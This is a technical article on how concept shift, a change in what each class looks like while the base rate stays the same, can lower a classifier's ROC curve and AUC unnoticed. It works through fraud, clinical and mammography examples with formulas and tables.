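# How concept shift can invalidate a classifier's ROC curve, and how to detect it

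## What an ROC curve measures and which changes leave it intact

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph of how well a binary classifier separates two classes. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War to describe how well a receiver detected enemy objects, and psychologists, radiologists and eventually machine-learning researchers adopted it. A binary classifier is any procedure that sorts cases into a positive and a negative class, such as fraudulent and honest accounts, or patients with and without a disease. Most classifiers give each case a score, which is higher when the positive class is more likely. The user picks a threshold and treats every case that scores above it as positive.

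The ROC curve is appealing largely because it does not depend on how common the positive class is. If a fraud team measures a curve on last year's accounts and the amount of fraud then doubles, the team can keep using the curve as long as fraudulent and honest accounts each look the way they did last year. If either kind has changed, the curve can drop even when the amount of fraud stays the same.

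### From scores to a curve

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The base rate, meaning the share of positives among all cases, is then 10%. At some threshold the counts might come out like this (a "confusion table"):

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Negative cases | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that score above the threshold, here 80/100 = 0.80. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that score above it, here 90/900 = 0.10. Medical writers call the TPR sensitivity and 1 − FPR specificity. The operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

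The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. As the threshold falls, both rates rise or stay the same, and the curve runs from (0, 0), where no case is classified as positive, to (1, 1), where every case is. A perfect classifier's curve passes through the top left corner. Random scores give the diagonal, apart from sampling noise.

The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) summarizes the ROC curve in one number, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. For example, if three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negatives score 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all four negatives. The one at 0.4 scores higher than two, ties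 with one and scores lower than one. The AUC is therefore 10.5/12 = 0.875.

### Why the base rate drops out

Write $s(x)$ for the score of a case with inputs $x$, and $y=1$ or $y=0$ for its class. At a threshold $t$,

$$\mathrm{TPR}(t)=P(s(x)>t\mid y=1)=\int \mathbf{1}[s(x)>t]\;p(x\mid y=1)\,dx$$

$$\mathrm{FPR}(t)=P(s(x)>t\mid y=0)=\int \mathbf{1}[s(x)>t]\;p(x\mid y=0)\,dx$$

Each rate is an average over one class only. The base rate $P(y=1)$ appears in neither line, so a change in the base rate alone cannot move any point of the curve, or the area under it. In the example with twelve pairs, replacing every negative by two copies of itself gives 21 wins out of 24, which is 0.875 again. (This holds for the true curve. An estimate from ten positives will be jagged whatever the true curve looks like.)

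Both lines do contain $p(x\mid y)$, the class-conditional distribution of the inputs, so the ROC curve can change if that distribution changes.

Precision, the share of true positives among the cases above the threshold, behaves quite differently, and so does accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. With $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\mathrm{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},\qquad \mathrm{accuracy}=\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

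Holding the operating point from the confusion table fixed and varying only the base rate gives:

| Base rate | TPR | FPR | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling every case negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 88.9% | 85.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 47.1% | 89.0% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 7.5% | 89.9% | 99% |

As positives become rare, precision falls sharply even though the classifier's true and false positive rates are unchanged. Accuracy rises slowly, but at a base rate of 10% the classifier is already less accurate than a rule that labels every case negative.

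The curve also depends only on the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to them leaves it unchanged. If every score in both classes rises by the same amount, the curve stays the same, but the operating point moves along it because more cases now exceed the old threshold.

### The reputation for robustness

In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett built a method on this property because people who build a classifier seldom know the base rate or error costs it will face. In fraud detection, the amount of fraud changes from month to month, costs change with staffing, and many systems have to work for years. Choosing the classifier with the highest accuracy means choosing the best one for a single set of conditions. Provost and Fawcett point out that with 999 negatives for every positive, a classifier that always answers "negative"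 is 99.9% accurate.

Their remedy keeps the two rates apart from the conditions. If a missed positive costs $c_{FN}$ and a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, the expected cost per case at an operating point is

$$\pi\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,c_{FN}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,c_{FP}.$$

All points with the same cost therefore lie on a straight line with slope $(1-\pi)c_{FP}/(\pi c_{FN})$. Moving this line towards the upper left lowers the cost, so the best available point is the last one where the line still touches a curve. If negatives outnumber positives five to one and both errors cost the same, the slope is 5, which favours a point with few false alarms. If a missed positive instead costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5 and the best point moves towards the upper right. When the base rate or the costs change, the user computes a new slope and needs no new test data. Provost and Fawcett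 also combine several classifiers along the outer boundary of their curves, and prove that the combination's expected cost is no higher than that of any member, whatever the base rate and costs.

The theorem is correct, but it is easy to read too much into its wording. "Class distribution" in that paper means the proportions of the two classes, or the base rate, and the proof takes every point on every curve as given. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a change in what the positives or negatives look like. Fawcett's 2006 tutorial, *An introduction to ROC analysis*, also presents insensitivity to class proportions as an advantage of the method, and many practitioners know the property from there. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, had already urged caution about relying on it. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb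 and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the concern applies mainly to one of two kinds of domain.

A newer result makes the link between AUC and base rates explicit. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, show that AUC is an average of accuracy over a range of base rates. Their result needs a calibrated score, one that equals the actual frequency of positives among the cases given that score. Take the reference data (the labelled data on which the curve was measured), reweight them so that half the weight falls on positives, and adjust the scores so that they are calibrated for that balance. Now draw a score $t$ at random from the reweighted data, set the base rate to $1-t$, and measure accuracy at the best threshold for that base rate, which turns out to be $t$ itself. Then

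$$\mathrm{AUC}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{accuracy\ at\ base\ rate\ }1-t\mathrm{,\ threshold\ }t\big].$$

(The printed theorem has an extra factor of one half. This looks like a slip, since it would give a perfect classifier an AUC of 0.5.)

The formula is easy to check for a model that gives half the balanced data a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. Drawing $t=0.8$ gives a base rate of 20% and an accuracy of 0.8. Drawing $t=0.2$ gives a base rate of 80%, where no threshold does better than calling every case positive, and the accuracy is again 0.8. Counting pairs directly also gives an AUC of 0.80.

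The model's own scores determined the base rates of 20% and 80%. A more confident model, with scores of 0.95 and 0.05, is averaged over base rates of 5% and 95% instead. Flores and colleagues consider this a defect because two models tested on the same data are averaged over different populations, and neither population need resemble the clinic where a doctor will use the model. The derivation also changes the base rate only by reweighting whole classes, which matters more for whether an old AUC still holds. The mix of cases within each class stays the same, so however wide the range of base rates, the average never includes a population whose positives look different from those in the test data.

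### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Researchers disagree on what to call the different ways in which deployment data, the cases a classifier meets in use, can differ from the reference data. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the competing definitions and proposed a standard set. They call any change in the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ dataset shift, and sort the changes by factoring that distribution as either $P(y\mid x)P(x)$ or $P(x\mid y)P(y)$, depending on the direction of cause. They use the first form for credit card fraud, where they say the user's behaviour determines the label, and the second for medical diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms.

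Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in the base rate $P(y)$ while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. In their example, the positives cluster around 2 on a single input and the negatives around −2, and the share of positives rises from 50% to 70% while the clusters stay in place. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the posterior $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same, so a case with given inputs is as likely to be positive as before.

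Their definition of concept shift depends on the direction of causation. If the inputs determine the label, concept shift means that $P(y\mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ does not. If the label determines the inputs, it means that $P(x\mid y)$ changes and $P(y)$ does not. From here on, "concept shift" means a change in $P(x\mid y)$ at a constant base rate, whatever the direction of causation, because that is the change that can alter an ROC curve.

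| Change | What stays the same | What changes | Effect on the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | $P(x\mid y)$ | $P(y)$ | None |
| Covariate shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | Usually moves it |
| Concept shift, as used here | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | Can move it |
| Concept shift, as a change in the posterior | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | Usually moves it |

("Can", because the change may concern inputs that have no influence on the score.)

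The meanings of these terms vary across the literature. Many authors, including most who write about monitoring classifiers without labels, use "concept shift" or "concept drift" for a change in $P(y\mid x)$, often without requiring $P(x)$ to stay fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues even found one paper that defines "covariate shift" as a change in $P(y\mid x)$, the opposite of its usual meaning.

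The difference matters because the posterior and the ROC curve can change independently. By Bayes' rule, $P(y\mid x)=P(x\mid y)P(y)/P(x)$, so a pure label shift alters the posterior. For example, a case with a 50% chance of being positive at a base rate of 10% has about an 8% chance at a base rate of 1%, if nothing else changes. Someone monitoring $P(y\mid x)$ would report a shift even though the ROC curve had not changed.

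The ROC curve can also change when the posterior and the base rate stay the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with inputs that cluster around −2 and 2 and then move to −1 and 1, while the posterior remains a fixed S-shaped function centred on zero. The example is symmetric, so the base rate is one half both before and after. But more cases of both classes now lie near the boundary, so $P(x\mid y)$ is different and the AUC is a little lower. Their scheme classifies the example as covariate shift because of the causal direction, but it affects the ROC curve as any other concept shift would.

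Both factors of $P(x\mid y)P(y)$ can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard this as rarer than the other shifts and, as of 2012, impossible to solve. Only the change in $P(x\mid y)$ can affect the ROC curve, because the curve does not depend on the base rate $P(y)$.

### Why the failure is silent

People tend to notice a label shift. If the base rate goes from 1% to 10% at the operating point used above, the number of alarms per 1,000 cases rises from 107 to 170, and anyone recording confirmed positives sees many more of them. Concept shift leaves the base rate unchanged by definition, so the statistic teams are most likely to watch looks normal. The software also raises no error, because its inputs still have the expected format and its scores still fall in the expected range.

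A drop in the true positive rate may barely change the number of alarms. Suppose the base rate is 1%, the false positive rate stays at 0.10, and the positives change so that the classifier catches 50% of them instead of 80%. Alarms per 1,000 cases fall from 107 to 104, because nearly all of them were false alarms to begin with, and accuracy falls from 89.9% to 89.6%. Measuring the drop in the true positive rate requires labels for the new cases, especially the positives that the classifier missed, and in many settings those labels arrive months later or never. Until someone collects them, there is no obvious reason to revise the documentation, which still reports the AUC from the reference data.

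## How a change within the classes moves the curve

The drop in the area under the curve (AUC) depends on how much the overlap between the two classes' scores has increased, and a few short formulas are enough to calculate it. The number of alarms is a poor guide to this drop. In one example below, the AUC falls by a fifth while the classifier raises exactly as many alarms as before, and in another, the alarms nearly double while the AUC does not change.

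### The area from two score distributions

Write $S_+$ for the score of a random positive and $S_-$ for the score of a random negative. With half credit for ties,

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(S_+>S_-)+\tfrac12P(S_+=S_-).$$

Continuous scores never tie, so the second term is zero. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022), a paper on performance guarantees under changing data, treats the AUC as an average over pairs of one positive and one negative. Each pair contributes between 0 and 1, which gives a crude limit on how far the AUC can move. If a tenth of the positives change and everything else stays the same, it can move by at most 0.1.

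An exact answer needs the shape of the two distributions. Suppose the negatives' scores are normal with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the positives' scores are normal with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$. The two members of a pair are independent, so the difference $S_+-S_-$ is also normal, with mean $\mu_1-\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

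$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give an equivalent formula and also the curve itself, which in the present notation is

$$\mathrm{TPR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0+\sigma_0\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR})}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

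(In credit scoring a low score usually means default, so the version in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) has the two means the other way round.)

Suppose negatives have a mean score of 0 and positives a mean score of 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then $1.5/\sqrt2=1.061$ and the AUC is 0.856. If the positives' mean falls to 1.0, the AUC falls to 0.760. It also falls to 0.760 if the means stay the same and both standard deviations grow to 1.5. The classes can therefore become harder to separate without a change in either mean, and a monitoring report that contains only mean scores would not show it.

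Real scores are rarely normal. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review for clinical researchers, calls the model theoretical and recommends counting pairs when the data do not fit it. However, the model only requires that the same increasing transformation can make the scores in both classes normal, because such a transformation does not change the curve.

### Example A: a new kind of positive

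Most classes contain several kinds of case. Fraudulent accounts may belong to bots, to thieves using stolen cards and to customers who never intended to pay, and the proportions of these kinds are the subclass mix. Suppose kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the positives. A random positive is of kind $k$ with probability $w_k$, so

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_k w_k\,P(S_k>S_-)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{AUC}_k,$$

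where $\mathrm{AUC}_k$ compares positives of kind $k$ with all negatives (and ties again count half). The true positive rate at any threshold is a weighted average with the same weights. If a new kind with area $\mathrm{AUC}_{new}$ takes over a share $w$ of the positives, the loss is simply $w(\mathrm{AUC}_{old}-\mathrm{AUC}_{new})$.

In example A, 10% of accounts are fraudulent. Honest accounts have scores from $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and fraudulent accounts have scores from $N(1.5,1)$. The AUC is 0.856, as above. The fraud team sets its threshold at 1.282, where 10% of honest accounts trigger an alarm. Then a new scheme comes to account for 40% of the fraud, while the total amount of fraud stays the same. Because the scheme's accounts look almost honest, their scores come from $N(0.3,1)$.

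The new scheme's AUC is $\Phi(0.3/\sqrt2)=0.584$, so the AUC for all fraud becomes $0.6\times0.856+0.4\times0.584=0.747$. The old threshold still catches 58.6% of the old kind of fraud, but it catches only 16.3% of the new scheme, not much more than the 10% of honest accounts it flags.

| Example A | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.856 | 0.747 |
| False positive rate | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| True positive rate | 0.586 | 0.417 |
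| Share of accounts above the threshold | 14.9% | 13.2% |
| Precision | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| Missed frauds per 1,000 accounts | 41 | 58 |

The team misses 40% more fraud than before and sees 17 fewer alarms per 1,000 accounts. When the negatives stay the same, the overall share above the threshold changes by the base rate times the change in the true positive rate. Here that is only $0.1\times0.169=0.017$, so there is little change for a test on unlabelled scores to detect.

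If the classifier had been unable to tell the new scheme from honest business, the scheme's AUC would have been 0.5 and the total AUC 0.713. Fraudsters who know what the classifier looks for can lower the total further by making their accounts look safer than the average honest account, which brings their own AUC below 0.5.

When the negatives also come in several kinds, each kind of positive meets each kind of negative, and the formula needs a double sum. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove that

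$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_i\sum_j w^+_i\,w^-_j\,\mathrm{AUC}_{ij},$$

where $w^+_i$ is the share of positives in cluster $i$, $w^-_j$ is the share of negatives in cluster $j$, and $\mathrm{AUC}_{ij}$ compares the two. Sudjianto and Liu believe that their decomposition is the first of its kind, but *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), on biased labels in medical data, already gives the formula for two groups.

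Their toy data have six cases. In one cluster, two positives score 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative scores 0.4. In the other, a positive scores 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.3. The positives in the first cluster score higher than every negative, and the positive in the second scores higher than two of the three, so the AUC is $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times\tfrac23=0.889$. If two thirds of the positives instead resembled the one that scores 0.6, the AUC would fall to $\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times\tfrac23=0.778$, even though the classifier would still give each kind of case the same score.

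Averaging the AUCs measured inside each cluster would miss part of this, because it leaves out every pair whose members come from different clusters. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a drastic case. Number the groups 1, 2, 3 and so on, let half of each group be positive, and score every case at four times its group number, plus one if it is positive. Within each group the classifier is perfect. Between groups, the case from the higher-numbered group always wins, whatever its label. If all cases come from one group, the AUC is 1. If they come equally from two groups it is 0.75, and with three it is 0.667. The base rate is 50% throughout and nothing inside any group has changed. (The same mechanism can make one classifier overtake another when only the mix changes.)

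### What must change when the base rate does not

Example A changed the positives directly. People who watch a deployed classifier usually think in terms of its inputs and of the risk attached to them, and Bayes' rule connects the two descriptions:

$$P(x\mid y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)\,P(x)}{P(y)}.$$

If $P(y)$ is fixed, the left side can change only if the input distribution $P(x)$, the posterior $P(y\mid x)$, or both change. Conversely, if either changes, at least one class-conditional distribution must change. This is because the base rate and the class-conditional distributions determine the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and therefore everything on the right.

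A constant base rate also restricts what these changes can look like, because the average risk over all cases has to equal the base rate:

$$\int P(y=1\mid x)\,P(x)\,dx=P(y=1).$$

If only the posterior changes, a higher risk for some inputs must be offset by a lower risk for others. If only the distribution of inputs changes, it must change in a way that keeps the average risk the same.

In example A, both factors changed. The new fraud has low scores, so the probability that an account with a score of 0 is fraudulent rose from 3.5% to 6.0%. For an account with a score of 2, the probability fell from 42% to 34%. Examples B and C each change only one factor.

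### Example B: the risks move towards the middle

A clinic uses a classifier that correctly gives half its patients a 0.1 risk of having a disease and the other half a 0.9 risk. Later the clear cases go elsewhere, and the clinic sees patients whose risks are 0.3 and 0.7, in equal numbers and still correctly scored. The base rate is still 50%, and patients with the same inputs are as likely to have the disease as before. But the class-conditional distributions change, as they did in the covariate shift example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues.

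Before the change, 90% of positives have the high score and 90% of negatives have the low one. A random positive scores higher than a random negative with probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ and ties with it with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$. Ties count half, so the AUC is $0.81+0.09=0.90$. After the change, both percentages are 70%, and the AUC is $0.7\times0.7+\tfrac12(2\times0.7\times0.3)=0.70$. If the clinic treats everyone with a score above 0.5, it treats half its patients in both periods, but the true positive rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the false positive rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

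The patients in the two classes have become harder to tell apart, but the scores are still calibrated, and the classifier is doing as well as any classifier can with these inputs.

For any calibrated score, the whole ROC curve follows from the distribution of the scores alone. If $g(r)$ is the distribution of the score over all cases and $\pi$ is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r\mid y=1)=\frac{r\,g(r)}{\pi},\qquad P(r\mid y=0)=\frac{(1-r)\,g(r)}{1-\pi}.$$

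Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, use these weights to compute the ROC curve that a calibrated model should have in a new population. A perfectly calibrated model's AUC can range from 0.5, when every patient's predicted risk equals the base rate, to 1, when every predicted risk is 0 or 1.

The same loss appears in a simulation from *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). The paper uses simulated patients in three settings to illustrate that discrimination depends on the inputs given the outcome, while calibration depends on the outcome given the inputs. Risks follow a Beta(5, 10) distribution for the general practitioner's patients and a Beta(10, 20) distribution for the hospital's. The paper describes the hospital as the high-prevalence setting, but with these parameters the average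 risk, and therefore the base rate, is one third in both places. The risk at given inputs is also the same, so only the mix of patients differs, as in example B. The hospital's risks lie closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.12. The AUC of a calibrated score, calculated from these parameters, is 0.650 for the general practitioner and 0.608 for the hospital.

### Example C: the labels move and the inputs do not

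In example C a classifier gives each of 1,000 cases either a high or a low score, and 100 of the cases are positive.

| | Positives | Negatives | All cases | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, before | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47.1% |
| Low score, before | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| High score, after | 50 | 120 | 170 | 29.4% |
| Low score, after | 50 | 780 | 830 | 6.0% |

The inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, so the scores do too. But 30 positives that would have had a high score now have a low one, and 30 negatives that would have had a low score now have a high one. With only two scores, the AUC is $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$. Before the change, the AUC is $\tfrac12(1+0.8-0.1)=0.85$. Afterwards, the false positive rate is $120/900=0.133$ and the AUC is $\tfrac12(1+0.5-0.133)=0.683$.

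Because the base rate and the distribution of inputs are both fixed here, any region of inputs that loses positives must gain an equal number of negatives. Although each class has changed a great deal, the overall distribution of inputs is the same, so no test on unlabelled data can detect the change.

Gneiting and Vogel prove that a score's ROC curve, the distribution of the score over all cases, and the base rate together determine the joint distribution of score and label. So if the risk at given scores changes while the score distribution and base rate stay fixed, the ROC curve must change too. Someone who knows that this has happened can conclude that the old curve is wrong without collecting more labels.

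Concept shift can remove all of a classifier's ability to rank cases. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate a change in the posterior with a single input that clusters around −2 and 2. At first, cases above zero are positive and those below are negative, and the input ranks them almost perfectly. Then the rule changes so that cases between −2 and 2 are positive. The input's distribution stays the same and about half the cases are still positive, but each class is now symmetric around zero, so ranking by the input gives an AUC of exactly 0.5.

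An analyst cannot tell from the new curve whether the change resembled example B or example C. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give an example that shows this, though they use it to make a different point. Their model has one input $X$, which is standard normal, and correctly gives the risk as $1/(1+e^{-X})$, with an AUC of 0.740. In one new population, the standard deviation of $X$ falls to 0.5 and the risk formula stays correct. In another, $X$ keeps its old distribution but has a weaker link to the outcome, so the true risk is $1/(1+e^{-X/2})$. The AUC is 0.641 in both new populations.

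The population with less spread and the population with the weaker link have identical ROC curves. In the population with less spread, $X=Z/2$, where $Z$ is standard normal. The risk is then $1/(1+e^{-Z/2})$, as it is in the population with the weaker link, and ranking cases by $Z/2$ is the same as ranking them by $Z$. The populations differ in whether the model's probabilities are correct, so an estimator that relies on those probabilities gives the right AUC in the population with less spread and too high an AUC in the one with the weaker link, as it would in examples B and C. If the input has less spread and the link is also weaker, the AUC drops to 0.584.

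### Example D: every score rises

If a software update adds 0.5 to every score in example A before the new scheme appears, the mean scores of honest and fraudulent accounts become 0.5 and 2.0. The means are still 1.5 apart, and the AUC is still 0.856. With the threshold still at 1.282, the false positive rate rises from 0.100 to 0.217 and the true positive rate from 0.586 to 0.764. Alarms rise from 14.9% to 27.2% of accounts, and precision falls from 39% to 28%. The probability that an account exactly at the threshold is fraudulent falls from 20% to 10%.

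The old curve is correct here and the old operating point is not. Moving the threshold up to 1.782 restores everything.

| Example | What changed | Share above the threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inputs and posterior | 14.9% → 13.2% | 0.856 → 0.747 |
| B | Inputs | 50% → 50% | 0.90 → 0.70 |
| C | Posterior | 17% → 17% | 0.85 → 0.683 |
| D | Inputs and posterior | 14.9% → 27.2% | 0.856 → 0.856 |

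A team that judged the old curve by the alarm rate would worry most about example D, where the curve is fine.

Scanners produce changes like this. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a breast cancer classifier and set its threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity on images from one manufacturer's scanner. They then tested it on scanners from three other manufacturers. The AUC carried over to all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity did not. On one scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.295. Mapping that scanner's scores onto the reference distribution, without labels, raised the figure to 0.651. This mapping preserves the order of the scores, so the improvement came from correcting where the threshold fell among them. On the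 other two scanners, the correction hardly changed the figure (from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640), because the misplaced threshold had reduced one kind of error and increased the other by a similar amount.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. With one threshold for all devices, sensitivity was 65.7% and specificity 95.4% on a Philips device, against 90.5% and 76.9% on a Siemens device. Both true and false positive rates were lower on the Philips device, as would happen if its scores were simply too low. Lowering its threshold from 23 to 16 raised sensitivity to 77.1% and reduced specificity to 92.0%. Blum and colleagues still consider this result poor, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using the software on some devices. But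 the Philips group contained only 35 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the improved sensitivity runs from 59.9% to 89.6%, so it is unclear whether the device has a lower curve or only needed a different threshold.

Example D also depends on every score moving in the same way. Movahhedrad and colleagues point out that transforming groups differently can change the overall ranking, even if each transformation is increasing. Suppose the update reaches a random half of the accounts and adds 1.5 to their scores. Within each half the AUC is still 0.856. An updated fraudulent account scores higher than a non-updated honest one 98.3% of the time, but a non-updated fraudulent account scores higher than an updated honest one only 50% of the time. The four kinds of pair are equally common, so the AUC over all accounts is $\tfrac14(0.856+0.856+0.983+0.5)=0.799$. Changing a single shared threshold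 cannot repair this, but giving each half its own threshold can.

### Changes that do no harm or raise the AUC

The ROC curve depends on the inputs only through the score. If fraudsters switch to a different web browser and the classifier does not use the browser, the distribution of inputs within the fraud class changes but the distribution of scores does not, so the curve stays the same.

Changes in features that the classifier does use can also cancel out. Suppose the score is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of the features, and the features are normal in each class with means $m_0$ and $m_1$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$. The normal-score formula becomes

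$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot(m_1-m_0)}{\sqrt{w^{\top}(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w}}\right).$$

If the positives' mean moves by $\delta$, the numerator changes by $w\cdot\delta$. With weights of 1 and 0.5, a fall of 1 in the first feature's mean and a rise of 2 in the second's change the numerator by $-1+1=0$. Both shifts are large enough that someone testing the features one by one would report them, but the positives' scores have the same distribution as before.

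The opposite changes can raise the AUC. If the new scheme in example A dies out, the AUC rises from 0.747 back to 0.856. If the clinic in example B starts to see clearer cases, it rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Van Amsterdam notes that a model can discriminate better in a new place than in its training data when the risks there are less concentrated around 50%, and that changes in two parts of the risk distribution can be chosen to offset each other, leaving the AUC constant.

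A higher AUC does not necessarily mean a classifier is better at detecting disease. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes a classifier with an AUC of 0.838 on screening exams from an American hospital, 0.892 on exams from a British database, and 0.945 on the two sets combined. About 31% of the British test exams showed cancer, against about 1% of the American ones, so most pairs of a positive and a negative exam in the combined data had a British positive and an American negative. The classifier tended to give British exams higher scores, so it could order those pairs correctly by recognizing where the images came from.

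This kind of advantage can disappear without any change in the overall base rate. Suppose two sites of equal size each have an AUC of 0.7, and every case from site 2 scores above every case from site 1. If 20% of cases at site 1 and 80% at site 2 are positive, then 64% of positive-negative pairs have the positive from site 2 and the negative from site 1, and the classifier ranks all of these correctly. Another 32% of pairs come from within a site, where it ranks 70% correctly, and it ranks the remaining 4% wrongly. The AUC is $0.64+0.32\times0.7=0.864$. Now suppose both sites have 50% positives, with the overall base rate still 50% and the AUC within each site still 0.7. A quarter of pairs now have the positive from site 2 and the negative from site 1, a quarter have the reverse, and half come from within a site, so the AUC falls to $0.25+0.5\times0.7=0.60$.

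### Equal areas and crossing curves

The ROC curve can change even when the AUC does not. The AUC formula for normal scores depends only on the ratio of the difference in means to the combined spread, so many pairs of distributions have the same AUC. Their curves can still differ because the curve's shape depends on the two standard deviations separately.

Negatives again start from $N(0,1)$ and positives from $N(1.5,1)$. If the positives' standard deviation halves to 0.5 and their mean falls to 1.186, the ratio is still $1.186/\sqrt{1.25}=1.061$ and the AUC is still 0.856.

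| False positive rate | True positive rate before | True positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.204 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.586 | 0.424 |
| 19.2% | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| 30% | 0.835 | 0.907 |
| 50% | 0.933 | 0.991 |

The curves cross at a false positive rate of 19.2%. At 10%, where the fraud team works, the true positive rate has fallen almost as far as in example A, but this time the AUC has not changed. Very high scores used to come mainly from unusual positives, which have now disappeared. At a score of 3, the ratio of the positives' density to the negatives' has fallen from 29 to about a quarter.

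Gneiting and Vogel show that an ROC curve is concave, bending towards the upper left throughout, only if the probability of being positive never falls as the score rises. With normally distributed scores, this requires both classes to have the same standard deviation. If the positives' scores are less spread out than the negatives', the curve starts below the diagonal and then rises steeply towards the top edge. If they are more spread out, the curve first climbs close to the left edge, and the team would have gained true positives at low false positive rates and lost them at high ones.

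The effect of such a change depends on the operating point. An investigator who can accept false alarms on only 1% of honest accounts now misses nearly all the fraud the classifier used to find. A screening programme that accepts false alarms for 30% of healthy people now catches 91% of people with the disease, up from 84%.

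## Judging in advance whether an old curve will carry over

Before deployment there are no new cases to measure, so a team has to use what it knows about the classes to judge whether the old curve will hold. Two papers in a 2005 issue of the journal *Machine Learning* set out much of what that judgement depends on. Webb and Ting argued that an ROC curve should not be expected to predict performance under a new base rate when the inputs cause the class, or when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies can change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach replied that this criticism was overstated, because in many domains the class causes the inputs, and the curve should hold in those domains.

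The exchange was about changing base rates, but a team with a steady base rate needs to answer the same questions, because in both of Webb and Ting's situations the classes themselves can change while the base rate stays the same.

### When the inputs cause the class

Webb and Ting's example is a golfer who plays when she is free and the weather is pleasant. Suppose a classifier uses only the weather and scores pleasant days higher. The golfer is free on half of all days, the weather is pleasant on half, and the two are independent. Out of 100 days she plays on 25, all of them pleasant, so the true positive rate is 1. Of the 75 days without golf, 25 are pleasant days on which she is busy. The false positive rate is therefore 25/75 = 0.333, and the AUC is $\tfrac12(1+1-0.333)=0.833$.

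Then she takes a more demanding job in a sunnier town. She is now free on 31.25% of days, and 80% of days are pleasant. She still plays on 25 days out of 100, but 55 of the other 75 are now pleasant. The false positive rate is 0.733 and the AUC is 0.633.

| P(free) | P(pleasant) | Base rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 0.3125 | 0.8 | 25% | 0.733 | 0.633 |
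| 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.167 | 0.917 |

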